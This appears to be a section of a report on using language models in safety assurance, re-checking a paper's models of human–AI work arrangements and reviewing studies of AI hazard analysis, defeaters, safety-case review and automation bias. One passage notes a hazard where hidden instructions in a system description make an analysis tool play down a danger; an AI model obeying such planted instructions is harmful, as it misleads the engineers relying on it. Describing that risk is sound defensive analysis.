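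The hazard analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* instructs the model to ask the engineer, after each major part of the analysis, whether anything is missing, and to suggest areas where it may have overlooked hazards. This should shift some of the engineer's attention from checking the model's output to searching for missing hazards. It does less to counter scope framing, because the model picks the areas it suggests. For example, a question about sensor faults is unlikely to lead the engineer to consider a driver who brushes the brake pedal and looks away.

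### Four ways to divide the work

In the formulas below, h is the share of issues that one person finds working alone, and a is the share that the AI finds working alone. Siddique sets h at 85% and a at 65%.

In AI-first review, the AI writes the draft and a person then checks it. Siddique calls this serial dependency and says researchers have adopted it by default without examining it. Use C works this way. Its result is a + (1 − a) × r × t × h, where r is the share of their ability that reviewers keep (0.168) and t is the share of the normal time they get (0.6). The AI contributes 65% and the reviewer adds three percentage points, for a total of 68%.

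In independent analysis, several people and the AI each analyse the system without seeing one another's work. A lead analyst then merges the results, removes duplicates and settles conflicts. Nobody reads a draft while searching, so framing, attention and self-doubt play no part. With k analysts, the share of issues found is 1 − c × m − (1 − c) × (1 − h)^k × (1 − a), where c is the share of issues on which everyone succeeds or fails together (30%) and m is the share of those that everyone misses (40%). For the remaining issues, h is the chance that each analyst finds a given issue, and a is the chance that the AI does. Three analysts and the AI find 88% of issues.

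The AI can also be limited to auxiliary tasks, such as formatting, filling in templates and cross-referencing standards, while people do all the safety reasoning. Use A is close to this. Quality is then h × (1 − e × d), where e is the chance that a supposedly auxiliary task involves a safety judgement and d is the share of issues affected when that happens. With e at 3% and d at 50%, quality is 84%. Gordian confused safety limits with operating ranges, which shows that a formatting task can involve a safety judgement that is easy to miss. If e rises to 15%, Siddique says quality falls to 80%, though the formula gives 79%.

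In the fourth arrangement, the person completes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing. Use B does this with a finished safety case. Shentu and Trapp (2025) built a tool of this kind, which suggests causes to add to an engineer's fault tree, and demonstrated it on a lane-keeping system. The result is h + (1 − h) × p × (1 − n) × a, where p is the share of the AI's useful suggestions that the person accepts (70%), and n is how far the person's list restricts the AI's search (30%). The AI raises the person's 85% to 90%.

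### Checking the numbers

All of these formulas except the one for auxiliary tasks start from 95%. That is the share the person and the AI find together when their misses are unrelated, as in the second-reader example (all but 15% of 35%). Every result below 95% includes a deduction for a problem that arises when people and an AI work together, and Siddique chose the size of each deduction.

He also derives a threshold for AI-first review, the share of issues the AI must find alone for the final result to match an unaided engineer's. He gives it as 74%, but his formula gives 84%. If the AI finds 74% of the issues, the AI and reviewer together find 76%, nine points fewer than the engineer alone. A threshold of 74% would be right if reviewers kept about half their ability to find what the AI missed, but he assumes they keep only a tenth. The correction strengthens his warning, because when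 the reviewer adds almost nothing, the AI has to be nearly as good as the engineer.

The 88% for independent analysis doesn't hold up as well. Siddique compares three analysts and an AI with one analyst alone, and reports a gain of three points. With one analyst and the AI, the formula gives 84%, slightly below his baseline. With three analysts and no AI, it gives 87.8%, against 87.9% with the AI. The two extra people account for nearly all of the gain, so the 88% is almost no evidence of whether the AI is worth having.

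The extra analysts also distort the comparison with AI-first review. Siddique attributes the whole gap between 68% and 88% to the way of working. If three people review the AI's draft instead of one, his formula gives 73% rather than 68%, which narrows the gap from 20 points to about 15.

There is another inconsistency, which makes independent analysis look worse than it should. Its formula has a 12-point deduction for blind spots that everyone shares, and the other formulas don't. Yet an engineer and an AI who work from the same incomplete description will share blind spots in any arrangement. Because of the deduction, the formula gives 77.5% for one analyst with no AI, who should score 85% by definition. We can treat the arrangements alike in two ways:

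| Arrangement (one person in each) | No deduction for shared blind spots | Same deduction for all |
|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis, then merging | 95% | 84% |
| Human first, AI as challenger | 90% | 81% |
| One person, no AI | 85% | 77.5% |
| AI-first review | 68% | 66% |

The order is the same in both columns: independent analysis does best, followed by the human-first arrangement, a person working alone, and AI-first review. This reverses the paper's ranking of the top two. After the corrections, the warning about AI-first review still holds, as does the claim that an AI can help if people search before they see its output, but the claim that human-first work is the best of the four is not supported.

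### Changing the guesses

Siddique says that nobody has measured his parameters in safety engineering. He chose values that fit the research on automation bias, and he calls measuring the parameters the most important research opportunity his model opens up. He claims that the model's qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values.

We can test that claim by varying two of them. The first is the share of their ability that reviewers keep after reading a draft, where the paper's 17% is a strong effect and 70% would be a mild one. The second is time, with everyone given either the full schedule or 60% of it. The table again leaves out the deduction for shared blind spots and has one person in each arrangement.

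| Arrangement | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis, then merging | 95% | 83% |
| Human first, AI as challenger | 90% | 67% |
| One person, no AI | 85% | 51% |
| AI for auxiliary tasks only | 84% | 50% |
| AI-first review, mild effect on the reviewer | 86% | 77% |
| AI-first review, strong effect on the reviewer | 70% | 68% |

Independent analysis always ranks first because its formula is the same as the one for AI-first review, but without the deduction for reviewers' reduced ability. Human-first work beats AI-first review when people have enough time, even if that reduction is small. When people have only 60% of the time they need, human-first work falls slightly behind if the reduction is large and well behind if it is small.

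It is much less certain that AI-first review is worse than using no AI. AI-first review beats an unhurried person working alone if reviewers keep at least two-thirds of their ability and nobody cuts the schedule. It also beats a hurried person working alone by a wide margin. Siddique compares a hurried reviewer with an unhurried analyst, which is fair if the AI is the reason for the hurry. If the team only had 24 hours anyway, the fair comparison is with what its engineers would have found alone in that time.

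The time column probably underestimates how much people find when they search for themselves. The model assumes that someone with 60% of the hours finds 60% as much, but the early hours of a hazard analysis usually turn up the obvious hazards. The attention assumption has the same weakness, since a reviewer who spends 30% of the time searching may find much more than 30% of what a full search would. Even if the reviewer found 60%, AI-first review would reach only 71%.

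The paper's best results, 88% and 90%, leave out time pressure. Siddique expects time pressure to cut hours to about 85% of normal even under independent analysis, and he says it also applies to the first phase of human-first work. With 85% of the hours, human-first work gives 81%, worse than one unhurried engineer with no AI. A manager who adopts human-first work but trims the schedule slightly could lose the whole benefit.

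The effect of AI-first review also depends on the reviewer. With Siddique's other values unchanged, it improves the work of anyone who would find less than about 67% of the issues alone and worsens the work of those who would find more. A company that tested it on junior engineers could see a real improvement and then wrongly expect the same from senior ones.

An experiment outside engineering fits this pattern. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 people, most with little or no experience of the subject, prepared for a humanitarian negotiation from 15 documents. Some had no AI, some had a chatbot, some received a completed AI analysis, and some built the same kind of analysis step by step with the AI. Together, the three groups with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more of what experts had listed than the group without it. The step-by-step group scored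 about three points higher than the group given the completed analysis, but the difference could be due to chance. None of the AI groups was detectably better than the group without AI at naming the risks in its own proposals.

So reading a finished AI analysis did these people no obvious harm. However, the experts drew up the scoring list from the same documents that the AI had read. Issues that appeared in none of the documents could not count, and those are the issues most likely to be missed in a hazard analysis.

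### What each arrangement costs

AI-first review is popular because it is the only arrangement that replaces hours of analysis. In Siddique's example it saves 16 of 40 hours. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which summarises experiments on the order of work, reports that people who see the AI's answer first are faster and more confident. If a manager asks the engineers whether the tool is working, they will probably say yes.

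Independent analysis takes the most time. Three analysts need 120 hours, and merging their lists takes more time because engineers divide up the same system differently. One analyst and the AI need 40 hours plus the merging, which may be practical for the most dangerous functions. Reviewers of safety cases face a similar choice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), about a safety case for an AI model, recommends that review team members first examine the case independently to avoid groupthink.

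A company might try to save money by replacing the extra analysts with extra models. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even those built by different companies. Three models are therefore a poor substitute for three people, and may become a worse one as models get larger and more accurate.

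Using the AI for auxiliary tasks has few drawbacks but saves little time. Siddique estimates that it saves 30% of the time spent on them, which is three hours if formatting and cross-referencing take 10 of the 40 hours. He reasons that auxiliary tasks mostly require knowledge of the standards, which language models have, while hazard analysis also requires domain knowledge, experience of how systems fail in use, an understanding of the setting, and judgement. Someone has to decide which tasks are auxiliary, and someone else should check that decision.

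Human-first work saves no analysis time, because the engineer spends the full 40 hours and then reviews the AI's suggestions. This adds at most five points, and only if the engineer accepts 70% of the useful suggestions. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), eight veterinary radiologists judged X-rays before seeing an AI's findings, and they changed their answers in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. If the engineer accepted useful suggestions at that rate, the formula would give 85.3%, so the AI would add almost nothing.

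The radiologists' figure is probably too low for safety work. Only about half of the AI's positive findings were correct, so many of the refusals were justified. The radiologists also saw little more than a yes or no with a confidence score, while an engineer can think through a described hazard. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase in the time per image when radiologists answered first. This is less reassuring for use C, because radiologists have to read the X-ray anyway, while the AI was supposed to save the engineer from doing a first pass.

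People who brainstorm risks seem to prefer thinking of their own ideas before relying on AI. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), 54 people in ten workshops listed the possible effects of an AI product and proposed remedies. Teams used the AI less while thinking of ideas and more while grouping them and choosing remedies. In *Privy* (2025), a study of AI suggestions for privacy assessments, one practitioner deliberately wrote down their own ideas before reading the AI's, to avoid bias.

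The workshop results are a reason to expect modest gains, though. AI help improved the teams' work on six of eight quality measures for a chatbot companion, which everyone understood, but for a system that allocates donor kidneys it improved only the number of unique risks and the effectiveness of the remedies. Most assurance work is as specialised as the kidney system. Finding more unique risks would be useful in a hazard analysis, but Govers and colleagues studied assessments of the effects of AI products, and their participants were not safety engineers.

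A project can mix these arrangements, and Siddique advises choosing one for each activity. Tan worked through a similar approach for the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing. He divided the analysis into 17 units of work and recorded for each one what the AI does, what or who checks the result, and what happens if the evidence falls short.

An AI wrote the program that defines the spar's shape, and the program had to pass 23 automatic checks before anyone used it. Conventional software calculated the stresses. The stresses looked acceptable, but Tan had also required evidence that dividing the part more finely in the calculation wouldn't change the result. That evidence was insufficient, so the procedure sent the question to an engineer instead of passing the part.

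This shows how an organisation can decide in advance that a good-looking number is not enough. The method was run only once, by the person who designed it, and Tan makes no claim about safety or time saved. The automatic checks worked because there is a specification for a correct shape, but not for a complete hazard list. Use C would still need a person to search independently.

### Three questions for assessors

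Since a finished analysis doesn't show who did the thinking, Siddique proposes three questions for an independent assessor to ask:

- Which arrangement did the team use for each activity?
- If it was AI-first review, is there evidence that the AI performs above the threshold on comparable tasks?
- Where did the safety claims come from? If most of the failure modes came from the AI and people only edited the text, the analysis is roughly as good as the AI.

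The question about arrangements is the most useful, but an assessor needs more than the team's word, such as a record made at the time. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) recommends that workflow records cover the AI's tasks and authority, the points where people review or override it, significant errors, and the total effort, including checking and repair. For a hazard analysis, the record should also include the engineer's own list, saved before the AI ran. Saving the list takes almost no effort if the engineer wrote one.

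An assessor who relied on the published 74% threshold would accept an arrangement that, by the model's own formula, leaves the analysis well below an unaided engineer's. The corrected 84% is right only if the guesses about reviewers are right. A test on older systems can't settle the threshold, for the same reason that it can't qualify a tool for use C. For now, a team that used AI-first review to find hazards can't answer the threshold question convincingly, and the assessor should ask for another safeguard.

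Tracing where the claims came from works better if the assessor asks which hazards only people found. A high share of AI entries can be harmless, since a capable AI and a capable engineer will list many of the same hazards. If people added nothing, the assessor can't tell whether the AI's draft was complete or nobody looked for other hazards. In the lane-centring example, the assessor could then ask an analyst who hasn't seen the draft to spend a day on the handover between car and driver, where the missing hazard was.

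## How good the AI output is: the measured studies

Siddique assumed that an AI working alone finds 65% of a system's safety issues. Researchers have tested language models on assurance work since early 2023, but few studies have produced a measurement that could replace his guess, because most measure how much of a model's output is correct rather than what share of the safety issues the model finds.

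In the lane-centring example, all five hazards in the draft were real, so 100% of the output was correct. But the draft left out the case in which nobody is steering, so the model found five hazards out of six, or 83%. Anyone who knows the system can judge whether the entries are correct, but calculating the share of hazards the model found requires a complete list, which engineers rarely have.

The test results also go out of date quickly. Some papers dated 2026 report on models from 2024. Results for models from 2023 to 2025 are still a good guide to the kinds of error to expect, but not to how often a current model makes them.

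### Finding hazards

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports one of the earliest tests. A human analyst discussed three increasingly complex versions of a simple system with ChatGPT and used its answers to look for causes of hazards. Diemert and Weber graded the answers and concluded that a language model may be useful support for the analyst.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand. They varied the prompts, the complexity of the descriptions, and the way people and ChatGPT shared the work. They warned that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention because it is unreliable. According to the abstract of the 2025 journal version, it could outperform human experts "with careful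 design". That claim covers the prompts and the people as well as the model, so a buyer can't treat it as a score for the model alone.

*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides, describes a simpler test. The user uploaded the STPA handbook and asked ChatGPT for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed items such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, and none of its hazards had the form that the handbook requires. The mistake affects the substance of the analysis, because in STPA a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, and a broken component is only one possible cause. A list of broken components leaves out hazards that arise when every component works, as in the lane-centring example.

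Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini each carry out an STPA without help. They also had both models apply FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in everyday work can combine to cause an accident. The analyses from both models had weaknesses, but ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely.

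In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same diagram of pipes and instruments. Each model filled in a HAZOP worksheet dozens of pages long, which they compared with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of each model's accident scenarios were valid.

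Similar wording is easy to achieve in a HAZOP because every row uses the same vocabulary. One entry might list the cause of high pressure as a valve stuck open, and another as a valve stuck shut. The two share nearly all their words, but on most pipes only one is possible. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 86%, so buyers should ask what a percentage measures.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at 37%, the highest validity rate among the four models, only about 13 would be valid, and a reviewer would have to find and reject the other 21. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. Engineers usually prefer equipment such as a relief valve, because an operator can forget a procedure. Llama's worksheet cost about one cent, so nearly all the cost of using it would come from checking it. Lee and colleagues published these results in February 2026,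 but GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

Ben Fulford's recollection that his first model got about 80% of a HAZOP right is much more favourable. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) describe a more careful method, which they tried on a portable system for producing drinking water. They split the work into several prompts, gave the model worked examples, and asked experts on the system to review the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Better prompting and a looser idea of what counts as right may together explain the gap. Fraunhofer IKS, in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, warns that a single request for a list of hazards often produces inconsistent output that is hard to trace.

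Other recent work is less useful for judging accuracy. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, built a workflow that generates about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They had no industrial HAZOPs to compare the rows with, so they relied on expert opinion and comparisons between workflows. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, compared model-written hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with those of experienced engineers, using criteria that included completeness. Seldon highlights strengths in documentation, traceability and knowledge transfer, which would be useful in use A, but not an ability to find more hazards.

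### Medical devices and public examples

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, published from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 26 discuss ideas without a full implementation, and 38 rely mainly on writing good prompts. Only a few concern medical devices. In the prompting studies, models repeatedly miss rare hazards, write generic or duplicate entries, leave assumptions unstated, and propose weak protective measures.

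Their example of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, shows why rare hazards are a particular problem in medicine. The pump may have a fault, a nurse under time pressure may enter the wrong dose, an alarm may mislead, or a patient may be unusually sensitive to the drug. The same fault can be trivial for one patient and fatal for another. Much of the knowledge about these hazards is in the manufacturer's complaint files and test reports, which are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

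Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a system that links every generated entry to its source and records an expert's decision on the entry. They have planned an evaluation of its coverage, unsupported claims, duplicates and review effort on unpublished devices. These are the right measures, and the results would be much more useful to a manufacturer than another feasibility study.

Testing on unpublished devices matters because a model's training data may include published ones. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked models for failure modes, protective measures and FMEA tables for six consumer products, and product safety experts assessed the results. The Society for Risk Analysis's *Can AI Analyze Risks Better than Professional Risk Analysts?* describes the six as commonly recalled types of product. Recall notices are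 public, so a model could do well on such products by repeating known failures. That would help a designer who hasn't read the notices, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would analyze a new reactor or a new car function.

### Rating hazards

Engineers have to rate each hazard they find, and Wu and colleagues ran a large test of 2026 models on this task. They collected 3,000 hazard cases that certified engineers had written for car projects, and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of them. In every case, the malfunction is unintended drive force. Each model was told the road, weather, speeds and other road users, and given three solved cases as examples. It then described the hazard and rated its severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262.

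GPT-5.5 chose the right class in 41.5% of cases. Its macro-F1 score, the best of any model, was 0.261 out of 1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the cases in that class that the model found. Macro-F1 weights every class equally, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

As a baseline, Wu and colleagues wrote a short set of rules that uses no AI. One rule assigns the worst severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise goes by the difference in speed. They ran each model with two kinds of prompt, for 18 combinations in total. The rules beat 13 of these on controllability and 5 on the final class. So a company that uses a model to rate its hazards may get worse ratings than it would from simple rules like these.

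Most mistakes with the simpler prompt were probably ratings that were too high. But the nine models made the dangerous mistake of choosing QM in 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C. That rate rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first. For class C, the most demanding class in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

Written reasoning gives reviewers something to check, but in this test it nearly tripled the most dangerous error, rating a serious hazard as QM. The problem didn't show in overall accuracy, which rose with written reasoning for at least six of the nine models, and from 23.7% to 53.3% for one version of Qwen. QM is common in the data, so a model that chooses it more often gets more answers right while missing more of the serious hazards. An organisation that tests a tool should count its QM errors separately.

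Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible hazard descriptions but rate hazards badly. The study's scores only partly support the claim about descriptions. The researchers had another model compare each description with the engineers' version, after checking on 180 outputs that its scores agreed well with those of certified engineers. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.97 for naming the people at risk, 0.63 for the harm, and 0.20 for the chain of events that leads to it. No model scored higher than 0.20 for the chain of events, which engineers use to decide whether a driver could avoid the accident.

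The test may be a little unfair to the models. In the case of the car that accelerates on a downhill road, the scenario Wu and colleagues print includes the 33 metres but not the slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail it never received.

Larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.5 (0.261), GLM-5.1 (0.260) and the lighter DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.259) scored almost the same on the final class, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.208. This suggests the models lacked something other than general ability, perhaps knowledge of how these engineers judge what a driver can manage. Wu and colleagues set aside 1,600 cases for training but used them only as a source of examples, so a model trained on a company's past ratings might do better.

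The input included both the malfunction and the hazard for the vehicle, so this test doesn't measure whether models omit hazards.

### Proposing defeaters

The best evidence on use B is a study Viger presented in 2025. A language model proposed 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The study dates from 2024 and, according to Yu and colleagues, used a GPT-series model.

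Three reviewers assessed the defeaters. A good defeater identifies the flaw, the claim it affects and the reason it matters, and about 52% were concrete on all three. About 5% were beyond repair, for reasons such as irrelevance or incoherence. The remaining 43% or so were vague in some part, but an engineer could sharpen them.

In the trial with eight practitioners, the participants added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their safety cases, or roughly one in three of the objections they read. A rejected objection isn't necessarily wrong, since the safety case may already answer it. The participants found the suggestions clear and easy to review, and especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass of their own.

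Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two human reviewers' ratings of the same defeaters. Each reviewer had given 0, 1 or 2 points for the flaw, the claim and the reason. One defeater objected that nobody had analysed how the cruise control's radar and machine-learning software work internally. It got 1 point for the flaw, which was vague, 0 for the claim, because it named no particular one, and 2 for the reason, which was sound.

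The two reviewers often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers agreed 56% of the time, when chance would have given 57%. The 52% figure for fully concrete defeaters depends on ratings like these, so different reviewers could have produced a noticeably different number.

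Rohlinger and colleagues also trained software to do the rating, using defeaters that the two reviewers had rated alike. It reached an average F1 of 0.84. It could save time on clear cases, but disputed ones have no agreed answer for it to learn.

Neither set of ratings covers defeaters that the model missed, but Bloomfield tried to estimate the total number of defeaters with a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch was about half of the fish in the lake. Bloomfield applied this to the lists of defeaters he got from ChatGPT and Gemini Pro. The formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of shared entries, so two lists of 40 that share 23 give about 70. He estimated a total of about 70 defeaters from an overall list of 40,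 and about 30 from the 20 most important ones. He called the numbers speculative and "not meaningful".

The same formula gives an estimate for the practitioner trial, where people alone found about 23% of the defeaters found and the model alone about 30%, if we assume that both found the other 47% and neither saw the other's list first. For every 100 defeaters found, people then had 70 and the model had 77, so the estimated total is 70 × 77 ÷ 47, or about 115. On that estimate, the model found 67% of all the defeaters, people found 61%, and both missed 13%.

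The 67% is close to Siddique's guess of 65%, but this may be a coincidence. The formula assumes that people and the model miss different things. If some defeaters are hard for both, the two lists overlap more than the formula assumes, the estimated total is too low, and the true shares are smaller than 67% and 61%. Even so, the calculation needs only two separate lists, so an organisation could do it routinely in use B.

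### Translating claims into logic

In early 2025, Bloomfield tested how well a model translates safety claims from English into the formal notation that checking software needs. He took 285 claims from real safety cases, removed identifying details, and had Gemini Pro convert each into a subject, a verb and an object. The model then translated the results back into English so that he could compare them with the originals.

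The English that came back matched the original directly for 101 claims (35%) and kept its meaning for another 148 (52%). For the other 36 (13%), the meaning changed or part of it disappeared. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and another lost the words "necessary to support safe operations".

Some changes made a claim stronger. Several inputs were titles or phrases without a verb, and the model supplied one. For example, it turned a phrase that began "Periodic review" into a statement that the review is performed, which the writer never claimed. A logic check would not catch this false confidence, because the new sentence is well formed.

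Translating back doesn't reveal every error either, so the 13% may be too low. Bloomfield's example is the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture". If the model had misread this as saying that the assessment is adequate, the English version would also have called it adequate, and the two translations would have agreed.

If each claim has a 13% chance of changing meaning and the errors are independent, an argument that depends on ten claims has about a 25% chance (0.87^10) of keeping the meaning of all ten. In practice the errors cluster in incomplete phrases and complicated sentences. Bloomfield recommends flagging those for a person to handle, which should help a lot.

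This is the closest thing to a published error rate for use A, since both tasks move approved content into another form. It probably overstates the risk there, because three slots can't hold every qualification in a safety claim, while a licence application has room for the full sentence.

### Reviewing and writing safety cases

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, released between May 2024 and May 2025, as reviewers of four published assurance cases, including those for an infusion pump and for part of a self-driving car. They asked the models whether each argument was understandable, properly constructed, sufficiently explained and able to withstand objections. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each five times, which produced 960 reviews.

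There is no official list of the flaws in these cases, so a human assessor scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt included detailed steps and a worked example. Its reviews were specific and well explained but often not much help. They scored between 1.1 and 1.3 for being informative but between 1.9 and 3.0 for being useful, with the 3.0 given for objections to the argument.

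Two goals in the infusion pump's safety case are labeled G3. One claims that the design prevents the pump from giving too much of the drug, but has no supporting argument or evidence. The other, about giving too little, does have support. DeepSeek-R1 found the serious gap in the first goal's support and suggested evidence to fill it. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported the same gap for both goals.

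All four models overlooked some unsupported goals. They consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels but sometimes missed others. A few lines of ordinary software would find them all, so companies should use such software to check the structure of a safety case and use the model to check the content. The models also criticised cases for relying on documents that the researchers hadn't supplied, a problem that a company could easily prevent by supplying its own files.

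The models gave the cases similar average marks but hardly agreed on individual ones. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, about what chance would produce. If a company asked one model whether a safety case was good enough, the answer would therefore depend heavily on which model it chose. The cases were also small, with at most 76 elements each, compared with 317 and 506 in the two that Viger's group used.

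There is less evidence on models that write whole safety cases. Rohlinger and colleagues summarise one study in which GPT-4 had moderate success in 2023 but lacked knowledge of the field. Another, from 2025, reported results that were "relatively good" but not good enough to certify a critical system without human involvement. A fair test would need independent experts to compare generated and human-written cases for the same system without knowing which was which.

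### What 2026 models have changed

The test by Wu and colleagues appears to be the only one that compares 2026 models with expert answers on any of these tasks. There seems to be no such test for finding hazards, proposing defeaters, formalising claims or reviewing safety cases. Current models are probably better at these tasks than GPT-4o was, but nobody has published how much better.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* contains one sign of progress. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 run an STPA on the hazard analysis tool itself. The resulting hazards include that a system description might contain hidden instructions that make the tool play down a danger, and that the tool might carry over details from an earlier project and mix up two systems. These hazards are specific, and they describe dangerous states of the whole tool, as STPA requires. ChatGPT's 2024 satellite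 list did not meet that requirement. The tool's own instructions may account for part of the improvement. The tool also labelled hazards like these "high" confidence, but this is its rating of its own work and does not show what the analysis missed.

Organisations can repeat the older tests themselves. Viger's group has published all 171 defeaters, its assessments of them, and software that regenerates the results and accepts new safety cases. Wu and colleagues have released their 3,000 cases. A company could run its preferred model on both, then on a few of its own past analyses that have never been public. The private cases are the better test, since newer models may have been trained on the published ones.

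### Results by task

The percentages below count different things, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Task | Models | Share usable | Share wrong | Did anyone measure omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards (HAZOP) | GPT-4o and three others, about 2024 | 19–37% of scenarios valid | 63–81% not valid | Only indirectly, through similarity to an expert worksheet |
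| Rating known hazards | Nine models, 2026 | 13–42% of classes correct with the simpler prompt | 15% of class A–C hazards rated QM; 41% with written reasoning | No, the hazard was in the input |
| Proposing defeaters | GPT series, 2024 or earlier | 32% adopted; 52% fully concrete | 5% beyond repair | Partly: people alone found 23% |
| Translating claims into logic | Gemini Pro, early 2025 | 87% kept their meaning | 13% changed or lost meaning | Yes, by comparison with the original, though some errors stay hidden |
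| Reviewing safety cases | Four models, 2024–2025 | No share; best average 1.95 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 | No rate; all four models invented some problems | Partly: models found at least half of the duplicate labels |
| Writing safety cases | GPT-4 and others, 2023–2025 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |

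## Whether expert reviewers catch the errors

Every position that allows generative AI in assurance work depends on an expert checking its output. Studies have found many errors in that output, from impossible HAZOP scenarios to serious hazards rated QM. Psychologists first tested how well people check automated advice in cockpits, and researchers have since run similar tests in offices and hospitals. Few of these experiments measure both the ability to notice a wrong statement and the separate ability to notice an omission.

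### Automation bias in the cockpit

Guerra and Khlaaf expect automation bias to make ordinary review ineffective. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and two colleagues ran a classic experiment on this bias in the late 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew a simple simulator through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and had to press the right button for each. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't.

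The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had it missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. At six other points the aid gave a wrong instruction, which the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 65% of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

The students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall. On the 88 events where it worked, they responded correctly to 83 on average, against 72 for the students without it. On the 12 where it failed, they got about 6 right, against nearly 12. The aid therefore added 11 correct responses and lost about 6. If a mistake on one of those 12 events matters more than about 1.8 times as much as a mistake on the other 88, the students without the aid did better. In assurance work a missed hazard matters far more than that, so a company that measures only average accuracy could record an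 improvement while its worst errors become more common.

The students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. An engineer who says that language models are unreliable may therefore still rely on one.

Professional experience did not keep pilots from making errors in a related trial. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, and afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

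Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. With ordinary instructions, they followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions from the aid on average. Students told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not reliably better. Students briefed on automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. Neither the order to verify nor the briefing reduced the number of events students missed when the aid did not flag them, which averaged 1.85 of six. Working in pairs and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect on either kind of error. The second person in each pair was also doing multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more.

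Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Skitka's briefing is a small exception for wrong statements, but her results for omissions agree with the review.

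### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose one task that looked similar but was beyond the model, and there the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

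In the experiment that found the 19-point loss, consultants with the same AI tool did better on one kind of task and worse on another. Siddique cites the loss as direct evidence that the way people and AI work together determines whether AI helps, but the experiment is better evidence that the task matters, which supports judging each use case separately.

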